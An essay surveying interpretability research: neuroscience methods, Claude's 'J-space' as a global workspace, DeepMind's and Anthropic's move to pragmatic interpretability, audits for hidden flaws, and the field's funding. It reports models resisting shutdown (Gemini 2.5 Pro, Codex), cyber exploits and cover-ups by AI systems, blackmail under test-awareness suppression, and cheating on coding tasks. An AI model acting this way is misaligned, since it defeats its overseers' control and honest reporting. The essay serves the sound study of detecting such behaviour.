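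The study is limited because Jonas and Kording recorded only the start-up of three games and used classic methods, and they warn against generalising from processors to brains. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, calls the paper controversial. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" because brains are variable and highly redundant, while a chip does the same thing every time. These differences are a good reason not to expect the same errors in a brain. They are less reassuring about the methods, because variability and redundancy should make lesions and recordings harder to interpret.

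Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, accepts the worry but proposes artificial networks as a better test system. They resemble brains more than a processor does, because they learn, spread their processing over many units and combine weighted inputs. Researchers also don't know in advance how a trained network works, which Lindsay considers an advantage because people who know the answer can let it guide their analysis without noticing. To test a method, researchers would use its output to form a hypothesis, predict the result of a new experiment and run that experiment, rather than compare the output with a known answer.

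When a brain recording doesn't make sense, neuroscientists can point to an unrecorded region or a change in the animal's state. Full access to an artificial network rules out those explanations, and if they still can't explain the network, Lindsay concludes that "the recording technology was never the only bottleneck". Several studies of artificial networks also found that strong tuning in single units mattered much less for performance than neuroscientists had long assumed, and sometimes went along with worse performance. Interpretability researchers should therefore be careful not to treat a neuron or feature as important just because it has a clear label.

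According to The Transmitter, Lindsay has since argued that the disciplines that study brains and AI could merge into one, called "neural systems understanding", and expects neuroscience to benefit most.

Language models are in some ways much easier to study than the chip was. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned more from lesions if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Interpretability researchers can do something close to this by writing two prompts that differ in one fact. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones and Claude answered "Sacramento", they learned much more than they would have by disabling features one at a time and noting which answers failed.

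Researchers must still choose a level of description. Neuroscientists often distinguish three levels, following David Marr: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36 + 59", the problem is addition, the procedure seems to combine a rough estimate with a separate calculation of the last digit, and the parts are particular weights and activations. Lindsay thinks most neuroscientists are looking for something like the procedure, though they rarely say so. A complete list of what every transistor does would describe the chip's real parts but leave out its registers and adders. Labels for every neuron in a network could likewise leave out any larger units the neurons form.

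### The global workspace in brains and in Claude

Neuroscience can also offer theories about what to look for. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars introduced in the 1980s, starts from the observation that most of what a brain does is unconscious. According to the theory, specialised processors handle vision, language and movement in parallel, largely without access to one another's results. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all of them, and being conscious of something means having it available in this way. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later proposed that the workspace consists of neurons with long-range connections, which are especially common in the prefrontal and parietal cortex.

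Experiments on people support two predictions of the theory. The first is "ignition", in which a stimulus just strong enough for someone to notice makes activity increase suddenly after about a quarter of a second and spread widely through the brain. A slightly weaker stimulus produces a local response that soon dies away. At the threshold, the same stimulus can produce either result. The second is that the workspace has very little capacity, which would explain why people concentrating on one thing can fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit.

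In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache find many of the functions described by global workspace theory in Claude's J-space, including report, reasoning and the sharing of one representation among many computations. Claude's designers didn't build in a workspace, so Dehaene and Naccache suspect that it may be a general solution to the problem of flexible thinking.

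They describe the experiment in which researchers swapped one concept for another as "a dream for neuroscientists". In the test with Spanish passages, Gurnee and colleagues' swap also led Claude to give "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and the franc as the country's old currency, though it kept writing in Spanish. Nobody can replace a single thought in a person's mind and see which abilities change as a result and which don't.

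Dehaene and Naccache also list differences, including that Anthropic had not shown anything like ignition when they wrote their first draft. In later tests with ambiguous evidence, the model's early layers represented the ambiguity, while the J-space in later layers quickly settled on one interpretation. A more direct test would show a model images of increasing contrast and check whether concepts enter the J-space suddenly while earlier layers respond gradually. Dehaene and Naccache would also like to see whether the same borderline stimulus enters the J-space on some trials but not others. Because identical inputs produce identical activations in the model, researchers would have to add noise or vary the input slightly, and the results would depend partly on how they did so.

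The capacity of the J-space is also hard to compare with that of human working memory. People can hold three or four items in working memory, while the J-space seems to hold about six separate ideas. Doing two demanding tasks at once causes severe interference in people, but Claude's performance fell only moderately when it had to keep a concept in mind while doing arithmetic.

The J-space consists of directions in the same activations that carry everything else and has no dedicated cells, whereas the theory predicts specialised workspace neurons in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache still think such neurons are likely, but they mention recordings from monkeys that suggest the prefrontal cortex may also use overlapping codes. Work on language models has therefore given neuroscientists a specific alternative to test.

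The brain's workspace also depends on recurrence, loops of connections that keep a thought active. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass through its layers. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the sequence of layers may partly make up for this, and so may feeding each output token back into the model before it produces the next. Gurnee and colleagues also point out that human working memory fades within seconds, while attention lets a model retrieve what it computed at any earlier position in the text. The model therefore doesn't need to keep a thought active to use it later.

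Finally, Claude has no body that feels pleasure or pain. Conversations don't change its weights, so it forms no lasting memories of its own experiences. Dehaene and Naccache think it probably lacks any sense of being a continuous self.

They proposed several tests from research on human consciousness, and Anthropic tried versions of some of them. In one, Claude read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, but not France. It then had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the "France" vector in the early workspace layers, Claude could still name France, but when asked for a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often. This is good evidence of a specific effect, because general damage from the ablation should have affected both tasks. The result also fits the idea that people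 need conscious access to a thought to override an automatic response.

Another test used sequences in which the first word determined the last. For example, whenever a sequence began with "violin", it ended with "river". According to preliminary results, ablating the J-space made Claude worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were next to each other. Similarly, in conditioning experiments, people can learn to link two overlapping stimuli without being aware of the link, but when a second or two separates the stimuli, they must be aware of the link to learn it.

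Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and two co-authors wrote a more cautious commentary in the same collection as Dehaene and colleagues, for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious. They distinguish access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it is like to have an experience. They consider Anthropic's study the strongest evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability has produced, but remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness. Experience might require a living body or some other condition that all humans meet, and a theory built by comparing conscious and unconscious states in humans could easily miss such a condition. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that any separate question remains once science has explained access.

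The Eleos researchers accept that some representations in Claude are unusually accessible, but they aren't yet convinced that these form a single workspace. Each might become accessible through a different mechanism. J-lens vectors might also have wide effects inside the model because the lens selects directions with large effects on the output. The researchers would find a workspace more convincing if the same mechanisms controlled what enters it and what it affects. Anthropic found attention heads that copy J-lens vectors particularly well, but its scores are averages, so each head might handle only part of the J-space.

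They also question whether tokens are the right units. The lens has separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", but may have none for "sheepdog". If Claude's workspace consists of concepts, the J-space only approximates it, and an estimate of the workspace's capacity based on the J-space could be too high or too low. Gurnee and colleagues could read and change every activation in the model, which no one can do in a brain, but they still had to choose what to count as one thought. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty choosing between single cells, patterns across many cells and whole regions.

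## Whether to aim for a full explanation or for useful tools

For most of the field's history, researchers hoped to work out everything important that a network does. Between December 2025 and December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both announced that this was no longer their main goal. Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, now think detailed understanding is more attainable than they had feared.

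### DeepMind's change of plan

Neel Nanda's team at DeepMind explained its decision in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still left large errors, and these weren't just noise, because bigger SAEs found concepts in them that smaller ones had missed. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models had also begun to generate long stretches of text and use tools as they worked, which left far more steps to explain. Networks designed to be interpretable from the start showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for leading models.

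The team thinks a network has some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help it perform. Researchers had made progress on the clear structure and very little on the rest, but the team believes that understanding the clear structure is enough for a lot of useful work.

It now measures progress with "proxy tasks", which researchers can attempt and score today in place of something they will need to do with future models. Its disappointing results with SAEs were a major reason for this, because it had spent months improving reconstruction scores without knowing how a better score would be useful.

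The team's favourite example is the 2025 audit in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it rose to about 8% when the researchers subtracted a vector made from a single pair of prompts, one about being tested and one about real use. SAEs did no better than this vector, and the method didn't require a detailed account of the model. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that ambitious reverse engineering was useless here.

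In another case, DeepMind's team investigated a model's behaviour by reading its chain of thought, without looking inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a terminal when it learned that the system would shut it down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown was more important. When the prompt stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

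DeepMind's team admits that, "in a strictly technical sense", it is giving up on complete reverse engineering. It can't rule out that this ambitious approach will work with more time, and it doesn't want everyone else to stop, but it wants people to judge the approach by what they can do with the results.

### Anthropic's reasons

Lindsey announced Anthropic's shift a year later, on December 3, 2026. Changes in the models motivated him more than disappointment in the old programme did. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so a monitor that reads only text may miss more. Lindsey cites both Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

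He also points to incidents in which Claude and other AI systems carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists two investigations of such behavior, one into recent cybersecurity incidents and one, from October 2026, into unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context led to the decision. A company that has to explain an incident to the public can't wait ten years for a complete theory of the network.

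Anthropic's team still does basic science. It studies how models generalise from their training, and it describes their cognition at several levels of abstraction instead of always starting from the smallest parts. The J-space research fits this description.

The two teams disagree somewhat about how to do exploratory research. DeepMind's team recommends setting a limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for an objective task that confirms the finding. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. The Sonnet 4.5 result began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Researchers on another project under Lindsey spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the activations that seemed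 to represent the assistant character. They could only then test specific ideas, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's team attributes this success partly to good taste and partly to early access to new models, which few other researchers have.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects more broadly that planning around payoffs steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replies that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps, and that these can substantially reduce the risks of AI. The historical examples are weak evidence, because we rarely hear about curious people whose projects led nowhere.

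DeepMind's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do. It is unsure whether ambitious reverse engineering in particular has too many researchers. Shallow Review (2025), a survey of AI safety research, estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, and its *Reverse engineering* page gives 100 to 200 for the older programme. These categories are loose, and the list of people associated with the pragmatic approach even includes David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind.

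### Goodfire's case for detail

Cammarata wants researchers to return to a network's own neurons and circuits, watch data flow through them and test explanations by experiment. He accepts that they may have to train a second network if the first really is a tangled knot, but he thinks networks mostly aren't.

If he is right, two of DeepMind's reasons become much weaker. Superposition would be less of an obstacle, and SAE errors would be a problem with one tool, not with networks themselves. Self-repair and the length of agentic tasks would remain just as troublesome.

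Cammarata also wants AI agents to run experiments on neurons at a scale that people can't manage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a million neurons and that each takes ten minutes to investigate. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 83 years. A thousand agents working nonstop at the same speed would need about a week. Agents could therefore make it practical to study a model in more detail than people can. Someone would still have to check their work, and even a million correct labels would not explain how the neurons produce an answer together.

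Anthropic's change of priorities doesn't mean it has rejected research on neurons. Shone and Dunlap studied neurons as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme and published their safety tests ten days before Lindsey's announcement. A method that starts from small parts of a model can still be judged by how well it works on a practical task.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company the goal of reaching the point by 2027 where interpretability could "reliably detect most model problems". He imagined something like a brain scan for a finished model, which would reveal tendencies such as deception or a drive for power. He expected the mature version to take five to ten years.

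Nanda became much less hopeful about the most ambitious version of this. Later in 2025, Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with him by saying that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". But Amodei's 2027 goal doesn't require a complete explanation, just as a doctor can detect most tumours without knowing how every cell works. Lindsey's new priorities are therefore compatible with that goal and may be a more direct way to reach it.

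Anthropic has not reached this goal as of December 2026. In the hidden-objective game, agents that had natural language autoencoders (NLAs) but not the training data found the root cause at most 15% of the time. In *AuditBench*, tools that read activations helped the agent a little on the easiest models and made it slightly worse on the hardest. Anthropic doesn't yet trust its production monitors as a main line of defence. The methods have found some real problems, including the faulty data behind the Russian replies, but finding most problems is a much higher standard.

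If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, there are about twelve months left. Research is moving quickly enough that a large improvement is possible, but judging by the published results, the goal won't be easy to meet. It's also unclear how anyone would know that Anthropic had met it. Nobody has a full list of a real model's problems, so researchers can calculate the share they detect only for flaws they planted themselves.

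### Ruling out a hidden flaw

A partial account of a model can be enough to find a flaw. Showing that there is no flaw is harder, because it might be in the part that nobody understands. Suppose the chance that a model has a hidden flaw is p, an audit catches a share d of such flaws, and models without a flaw always pass. After a clean audit, the chance that the model is flawed is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

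If p is 10%, the results are as follows:

| Share of flaws that the audit catches | Chance of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

An audit that catches 15% of flaws, about the rate the NLA agents achieved, is barely reassuring. One that catches 90% would be very useful, even though it can't rule out a flaw. But the calculation needs a value for d, and a rate measured on planted flaws may overstate the rate for flaws that arise by accident or that a model hides.

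In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says he sees no realistic world in which researchers understand enough of a model's messiness to give "robust guarantees". The old plan was to reverse-engineer a model to be sure it contained no deception. In his talk, Nanda calls this a narrow way to make interpretability useful.

Cammarata's figures don't remove this problem. If 2–4% of neuron poles remain unexplained, a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, has 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles. A flaw with a rare trigger might need very few of them. However, a model that schemes over many steps has to keep track of its plan, probably in representations that many later computations can use. Those representations may belong to the clear structure that researchers already read fairly well, but nobody has shown that dangerous flaws in general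 do.

Examining neurons can at least reveal that some reassuring test results are misleading. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and then check that it answers fewer test questions correctly. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of public models that had gone through this training with those of the original versions. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. However, the researchers had the original models for comparison and knew which knowledge to look for, so their task was much easier than searching for an unknown flaw.

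The parties would learn more from a large blind audit than from further argument. The audit should include models with and without flaws, and the flaws should be planted in many different ways, with some appearing only after a rare trigger. If auditors with detailed neuron descriptions caught nearly all the flaws that simple probes and conversations missed, DeepMind's team would have the practical benefit it asks for. If auditors kept missing flaws that worked through neurons Goodfire had labelled as harmless, adding more labels would be a poor way to check that models are free of flaws.

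### Descriptions without mechanisms

An NLA can describe an activation as suspicion of being tested without showing which computation produced the suspicion or what it affected. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique of DeepMind's approach, objects both that researchers can't trace which part of the activation led to the description and that the description may include invented thoughts of the very kind a monitor is meant to catch. The essay also argues that judging methods by measured benefits displaces research aimed at understanding. Methods that look inside a model require more resources than methods that don't, but have to compete with them on the same tasks, so only research that wins the comparison survives. The essay concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

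That choice seems too stark. Anthropic used the descriptions of the Russian replies to find faulty training data, and DeepMind's team solved the Gemini case by reading text and changing a prompt. Neither explanation included a mechanism, but people could check predictions from both without the original method.

Descriptions are less satisfactory for questions about intent. Nanda imagines a model that puts a serious security hole into important monitoring code. The model might be confused, or it might be working against its developers. He doubts that people will respond properly without a rigorous case for what happened and why. An NLA description that mentioned concealment wouldn't be enough by itself, because the concealment could be the verbalizer's own inference.

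Without a mechanism, researchers also can't be sure why steering increased misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5. Several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test but didn't make it blackmail anyone. The vector that did increase misbehaviour may have removed the model's awareness of the test more thoroughly, or it may have promoted misbehaviour directly. DeepMind's team raises the second possibility but doubts it. Still, the 8% is much better evidence that the original 0% was misleading than it is of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

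Past incidents could provide a fair test if developers had confirmed their causes by retraining the model. One group of investigators would get the transcripts and NLA descriptions, and another would also get neuron circuits or attribution graphs. Both would predict which change to the prompt or the training data stops the behaviour. If the circuits or graphs didn't improve the predictions, Anthropic could reasonably rely on descriptions for most investigations. If the first group more often gave fluent but wrong explanations, the critics would have a strong case that leaving out the mechanism matters in practice.

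### From single neurons to long tasks

Much of the evidence for readable neurons concerns what one neuron does on one token, but an agent may work for hours, call tools and write tens of thousands of tokens. The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, which makes many standard methods fail. A gradient measures how a small change in an activation alters the scores for the next token, but it can't track the effect through the random choice of that token. The change may make no difference, or it may switch one word and alter the rest of the task.

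One advantage of neurons over attribution graphs is that agents can describe each neuron once and reuse the description on any transcript, because the weights stay fixed, whereas every output token needs its own graph. But in the pruning tests, the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 286,000 neurons per token, or almost 29 billion activations over 100,000 tokens. Agents would have to choose which of these to examine, and the people reading their report would depend on that choice.

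Reading the chain of thought worked well for DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Lindsey's evidence suggests that it will reveal less in newer models. DeepMind's team advises researchers to try simple methods first and complicated ones only when those fail. If written reasoning becomes less informative, researchers who follow this advice will study activations more often, though the best tool may be a probe rather than a set of neuron descriptions.

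Long coding tasks in which a model eventually cheats would make a good test. Researchers could cut off each transcript well before the cheating, and do the same with similar transcripts in which the model stays honest. Using only the neurons active up to that point, agents would predict whether the model will cheat and which earlier detail to change to prevent it. Researchers would then check these predictions by running the rest of the task many times, with and without the change. If the agents clearly beat both a linear probe and a careful reader of the transcript, DeepMind's team would have good reason to invest in detailed explanations again. If the agents did no better even with nearly every neuron labelled, Goodfire would have to accept that understanding a model's parts isn't enough to understand what it does over a long task.

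## Whether the field is underfunded for its promise

In the essay that set Anthropic's goal for 2027, Amodei wrote that interpretability gets less attention than new model releases but is arguably more important. This doesn't show that the field is underfunded, because an important field may already have about as much money as it can use well.

The field is underfunded if one more dollar, or one more researcher, would do more good there than where it goes now. This depends on what the field could achieve and on how much it already has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the good a field does grows with the logarithm of its yearly budget x, in millions of dollars:

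good = k ln x

Another million dollars then adds about k/x. If k is 1 for interpretability, with a budget of $100 million, and 3 for safety evaluations, with $400 million, the extra million adds 0.01 in interpretability and 0.0075 in evaluations. Interpretability would be underfunded even though evaluations do more good in total. If k for interpretability were 0.5, the extra million would add only 0.005 and should go to evaluations. Nobody knows k for either field, and interpretability's budget is also hard to estimate.

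Whether interpretability is underfunded also depends on the funder, because each has different alternatives. A foundation might otherwise pay for work on AI policy, an investor might back another start-up, and a laboratory might pay for a larger training run. The field could therefore get too little from one of them and enough from another.

### Investors' money

Goodfire, whose funding is the easiest to trace, raised $207 million in three rounds over about 18 months. *Goodfire raises $7M seed* (Deng, 2024) announced the first round, of $7 million, in August 2024. The second, in 2025, brought in $50 million from investors including Anthropic. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* quotes Amodei, who called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable. The third, in February 2026, brought in $150 million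 at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders later spoke with Goodfire several times. The acquisition price under discussion was at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. OpenAI's staff had spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company.

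A valuation is what investors think the whole company is worth, not a research budget. If OpenAI had paid $5 billion, most of the money would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders. Even the $207 million has to last several years and pay for products and customer support as well as research. Still, these sums show that investors expect someone to pay for this work, and that at least one leading laboratory wanted it badly.

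### Grants and public programmes

Philanthropic money for AI safety is growing fast. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists what 11 funders gave in 2025 and what they expect to give in 2026, though many of the numbers are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
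| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| The other seven | About $64 million | About $80 million |

The totals are about $550 million and $1.8 billion. Both include some money twice because some of these funders give to one another, and the second leaves out two small funders with no forecast. Some of the forecasts are also rough. Longview's, for example, comes from doubling the growth in the first half of the year.

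All of this is for AI safety in general, including policy and training programmes. The bulletin doesn't give interpretability's share, but an older figure suggests it was small. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* lists $28 million in recorded grants for technical AI safety in 2024 from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Evaluations and benchmarks received 68% of that, which left at most $9 million for all other technical work, including interpretability. The total has since grown so much that interpretability's share may have changed.

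Some of the field's most useful tools began with small grants. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes two from July 2023. Neuronpedia, which now hosts interpretability tools that Anthropic and DeepMind use, got $2,500, its first outside money. Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, got $25,000 for six months of work and used it to release a popular library for sparse autoencoders. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute. Manifund picked these successes and is raising money for more such grants, so they are weak evidence of how the average small grant turns out.

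Government money is harder to add up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions seed grants from the UK institute of up to £200,000 each and £4 million in all, but these are for protecting society from the effects of AI. The institute also runs an international research fund called the Alignment Project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million contribution to it, but interpretability is only one of the subjects such a fund might support. In the US, the National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million in 2024 for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that lets academics run experiments inside large open models.

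The number of academic posts in the field is also unrecorded, because universities don't count posts by subfield. Private funders do pay for academic work. In 2025, for instance, Schmidt Sciences made 27 grants from about $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each. TDAI's *Event Recap* (2026) describes a seminar at Ohio State University that introduced faculty to funding from Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving.

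### The laboratories' budgets

The largest unknown is how much Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI spend on interpretability. They publish much of the research but not its cost, which includes salaries and the use of chips that could otherwise train models or serve customers.

A rough range is still possible. Shallow Review's 2025 estimates add up to between 130 and 260 full-time researchers, if nobody appears in both of its categories. Suppose that each costs between $300,000 and $1.5 million a year, including computing. These costs are invented, but they leave room for both a university and a leading laboratory:

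130 × $300,000 = $39 million

260 × $1.5 million = $390 million

The upper figure is ten times the lower one, and the true cost could still fall outside that range if laboratories give these teams very large amounts of computing power. Any specific figure for the field's funding therefore depends mostly on what is in the laboratories' private accounts.

### Comparison with AI development and neuroscience

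Spending on AI development is far larger than spending on interpretability, even after a bad month for fundraising. Dina's *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the target for its current round by $10 billion. Ghosts in the Machine's *OpenAI Wanted $30BN. It Got $11BN* (2026) reports that OpenAI had secured $11 billion by the end of October, and puts Meta's 2026 spending at $145 billion.

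The closest comparison in neuroscience is the US BRAIN Initiative, a public programme that develops tools for recording and mapping the brain. Its budget fell from $680 million in fiscal year 2023 to $402 million in 2024.

| Item | Amount | What the money is |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | Perhaps $39–390 million a year | A guess at salaries and computing |
| Goodfire's three rounds | $207 million | Capital for several years |
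| BRAIN Initiative, 2024 | $402 million | One year of public research money |
| AI safety grants, 2026 | About $1.8 billion | Expected gifts for many kinds of work |
| OpenAI's current round, so far | $11 billion | Capital for building and running AI |
| Meta's bill for 2026 | $145 billion | One company's spending, much of it on data centres |

Meta's bill comes to about $400 million a day, as much as the BRAIN Initiative received in all of 2024. Goodfire has raised about 2% of what OpenAI secured in a single disappointing round. If the guess above is right, the whole field costs between 0.03% and 0.3% of Meta's bill.

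The comparison with neuroscience is much less lopsided. Spending on interpretability might be anywhere from a tenth of the BRAIN Initiative's to nearly the same amount. The initiative funds only a small part of American neuroscience, though, which as a whole still gets far more money than interpretability. But recording from a model costs far less than recording from a brain, so interpretability should get more data per dollar, and matching neuroscience's budget would not be a sensible target.

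The small share of AI spending is weak evidence of underfunding too. Most of Meta's money goes to things like buildings, chips and electricity, which interpretability needs much less of, and doubling a data centre budget doesn't double the number of useful experiments on a model's internals. The small share does show that laboratories could afford much more interpretability, since another $100 million would be 1% of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year.

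### Why the field might get too little

Laboratories may underfund interpretability partly because their competitors share the benefits. Anthropic published its work on sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and the J-lens, and other groups soon used all three. Suppose a $10 million project would be worth $4 million to each of five laboratories. It would create $20 million of value, but no laboratory would pay for it alone. A method that prevents a disaster also benefits people who never bought anything from the company that developed it.

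Publishing research can improve a company's reputation or make hiring easier, and Anthropic has evidently found enough reason to pay for years of this work. Laboratories could also share the cost. OpenAI, for example, contributed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, but that is less than 0.1% of what it has raised in its current round.

The returns are also slow and uncertain. In 2025 Amodei expected a mature version of the technology to take five to ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, a payoff of $100 in ten years is worth about $39 today, and less than $8 if it has a one-in-five chance of arriving. Investors will therefore tend to favour research that leads to a product soon. A foundation can be more patient, but if the most dangerous models arrive within a few years, research that takes ten may come too late. Slow returns can be a reason to spend less on the field, or to fund faster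 projects within it.

Funders also find it hard to tell which work is good. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that the field "lacks clear signals of success" and agreed standards. Elsewhere in machine learning, a new method has to beat older ones on established benchmarks. Interpretability researchers get little reward for showing that a method is useful in practice, so many don't try, and funders have less evidence to judge by. This may help explain why evaluations, which produce numerical results, got so much of the 2024 grant money. Auditing games and tests such as *AuditBench* have begun to provide this evidence, though they measure performance on planted flaws.

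### What outsiders can afford

Lack of computing power and access to models could also hold back people outside the laboratories. For some experiments, though, the computing is fairly cheap. Assume that an hour on an H100 chip costs $3. The natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 chips, and the cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters needs about 3,800 hours:

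16 × 36 hours × $3 = $1,728

3,800 hours × $3 = $11,400

A university group could pay for either from a modest grant. But these costs cover only one successful run, and a real project includes many failures. The largest open models also need many chips at once. Companies sometimes offer enough support to help. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models. The credits are for Tinker, the company's own training service, so they won't cover every kind of experiment.

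An academic with $10 million still can't record the activations of closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra unless Anthropic or OpenAI agrees. Goodfire's new role inside OpenAI is an exception, but it depends on OpenAI's consent. For research on these models, a law or agreement that gave outsiders secure access might do more than a large grant. Money could then pay for people to use that access.

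### Why more money might not help much

Interpretability may no longer be underfunded, even if it was in 2023, when a few thousand dollars could start a tool that the field came to use. Goodfire's latest funding round was 21 times the size of its first, and expected safety grants have more than tripled in a year.

Much more money may soon be available. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes a possible $40 billion a year, more than 20 times the total expected for 2026, that depends on two AI companies going public. Anthropic has since done so, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), which also asks how likely the leading laboratories are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Laboratory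 employees, the OpenAI Foundation and probably several other big donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash would reduce funding for safety research at the same time as it hurt the laboratories. A field that expects this money should be careful about hiring people it can pay only while share prices stay high.

Several funders seem to have trouble finding enough projects. Manifund expects a lot of money from Anthropic and OpenAI but sees "a lack of good opportunities", and doubts that professional grantmakers can keep up. Coefficient Giving is looking for founders, and its *Project Tailwind* says that there are critical problems "that no one owns". Manifund's remark supports its own pitch for donations, because it offers to spread the decisions among many part-time grantmakers. But Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, probably wouldn't advertise for founders if it had more good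 applications than it could pay for.

Money can help relieve a shortage of people. Bloom's $25,000 helped an independent researcher become the leader of a government team. Fellowships and early grants can produce more researchers, but this takes years and requires experienced people to supervise them. In the meantime, a large grant may only move researchers from one organisation to another at higher pay.

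The methods themselves also have a mixed record. More money in 2024 would probably have paid for bigger sparse autoencoders, which have since disappointed on several practical tests. But the J-lens takes very little compute to fit, and natural language autoencoders helped find a real fault in training data. Funders can learn more from past disappointments about which projects to avoid than about how valuable the next one will be.

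*Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that spending heavily on interpretability may take resources from other safety work, including behavioural safeguards, safety training and the software that controls what a model can do. It argues that partial understanding and strong safeguards may be enough for ordinary services, and that waiting for full transparency would delay useful products and the feedback from using them. It asks investors to estimate how much safety an extra dollar buys in interpretability compared with elsewhere, which is the right test, but it offers no estimate of its own.

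Two grants from Coefficient Giving to nonprofits are examples of the competition. Redwood Research, which investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, has $36 million. Resolution, set up in June 2026, has $160 million, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. In Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, calls Resolution's grant his organisation's biggest for technical AI safety yet. It is almost six times the total of recorded technical grants for 2024.

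Resolution wants stronger grounds for confidence in a superintelligent model before anyone trains it, and doubts that the laboratories' experimental work can provide them. It is pursuing theory, experiments and heavy automation, and accepts that all of these could fail. Interpreting a finished model can't provide assurance before training, so Resolution may well be a better use of some of the money. Its work also overlaps with interpretability, since many of its staff came from Timaeus, which studies how training shapes a network's internal structure and began with $143,000 from Manifund's grantmakers in 2023.

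Manifund calculates that this early stake has grown 53-fold, to $7.6 million, by treating Timaeus as a start-up and the $160 million grant as a new funding round. The calculation measures how much a later funder was willing to pay, which is weaker evidence of a good investment than a result that made AI safer would be.

### A laboratory's next unit of computing

These objections apply mainly to foundations. They are weaker against the idea that laboratories should spend more, because laboratories already have the models, the chips and many of the people they would need.

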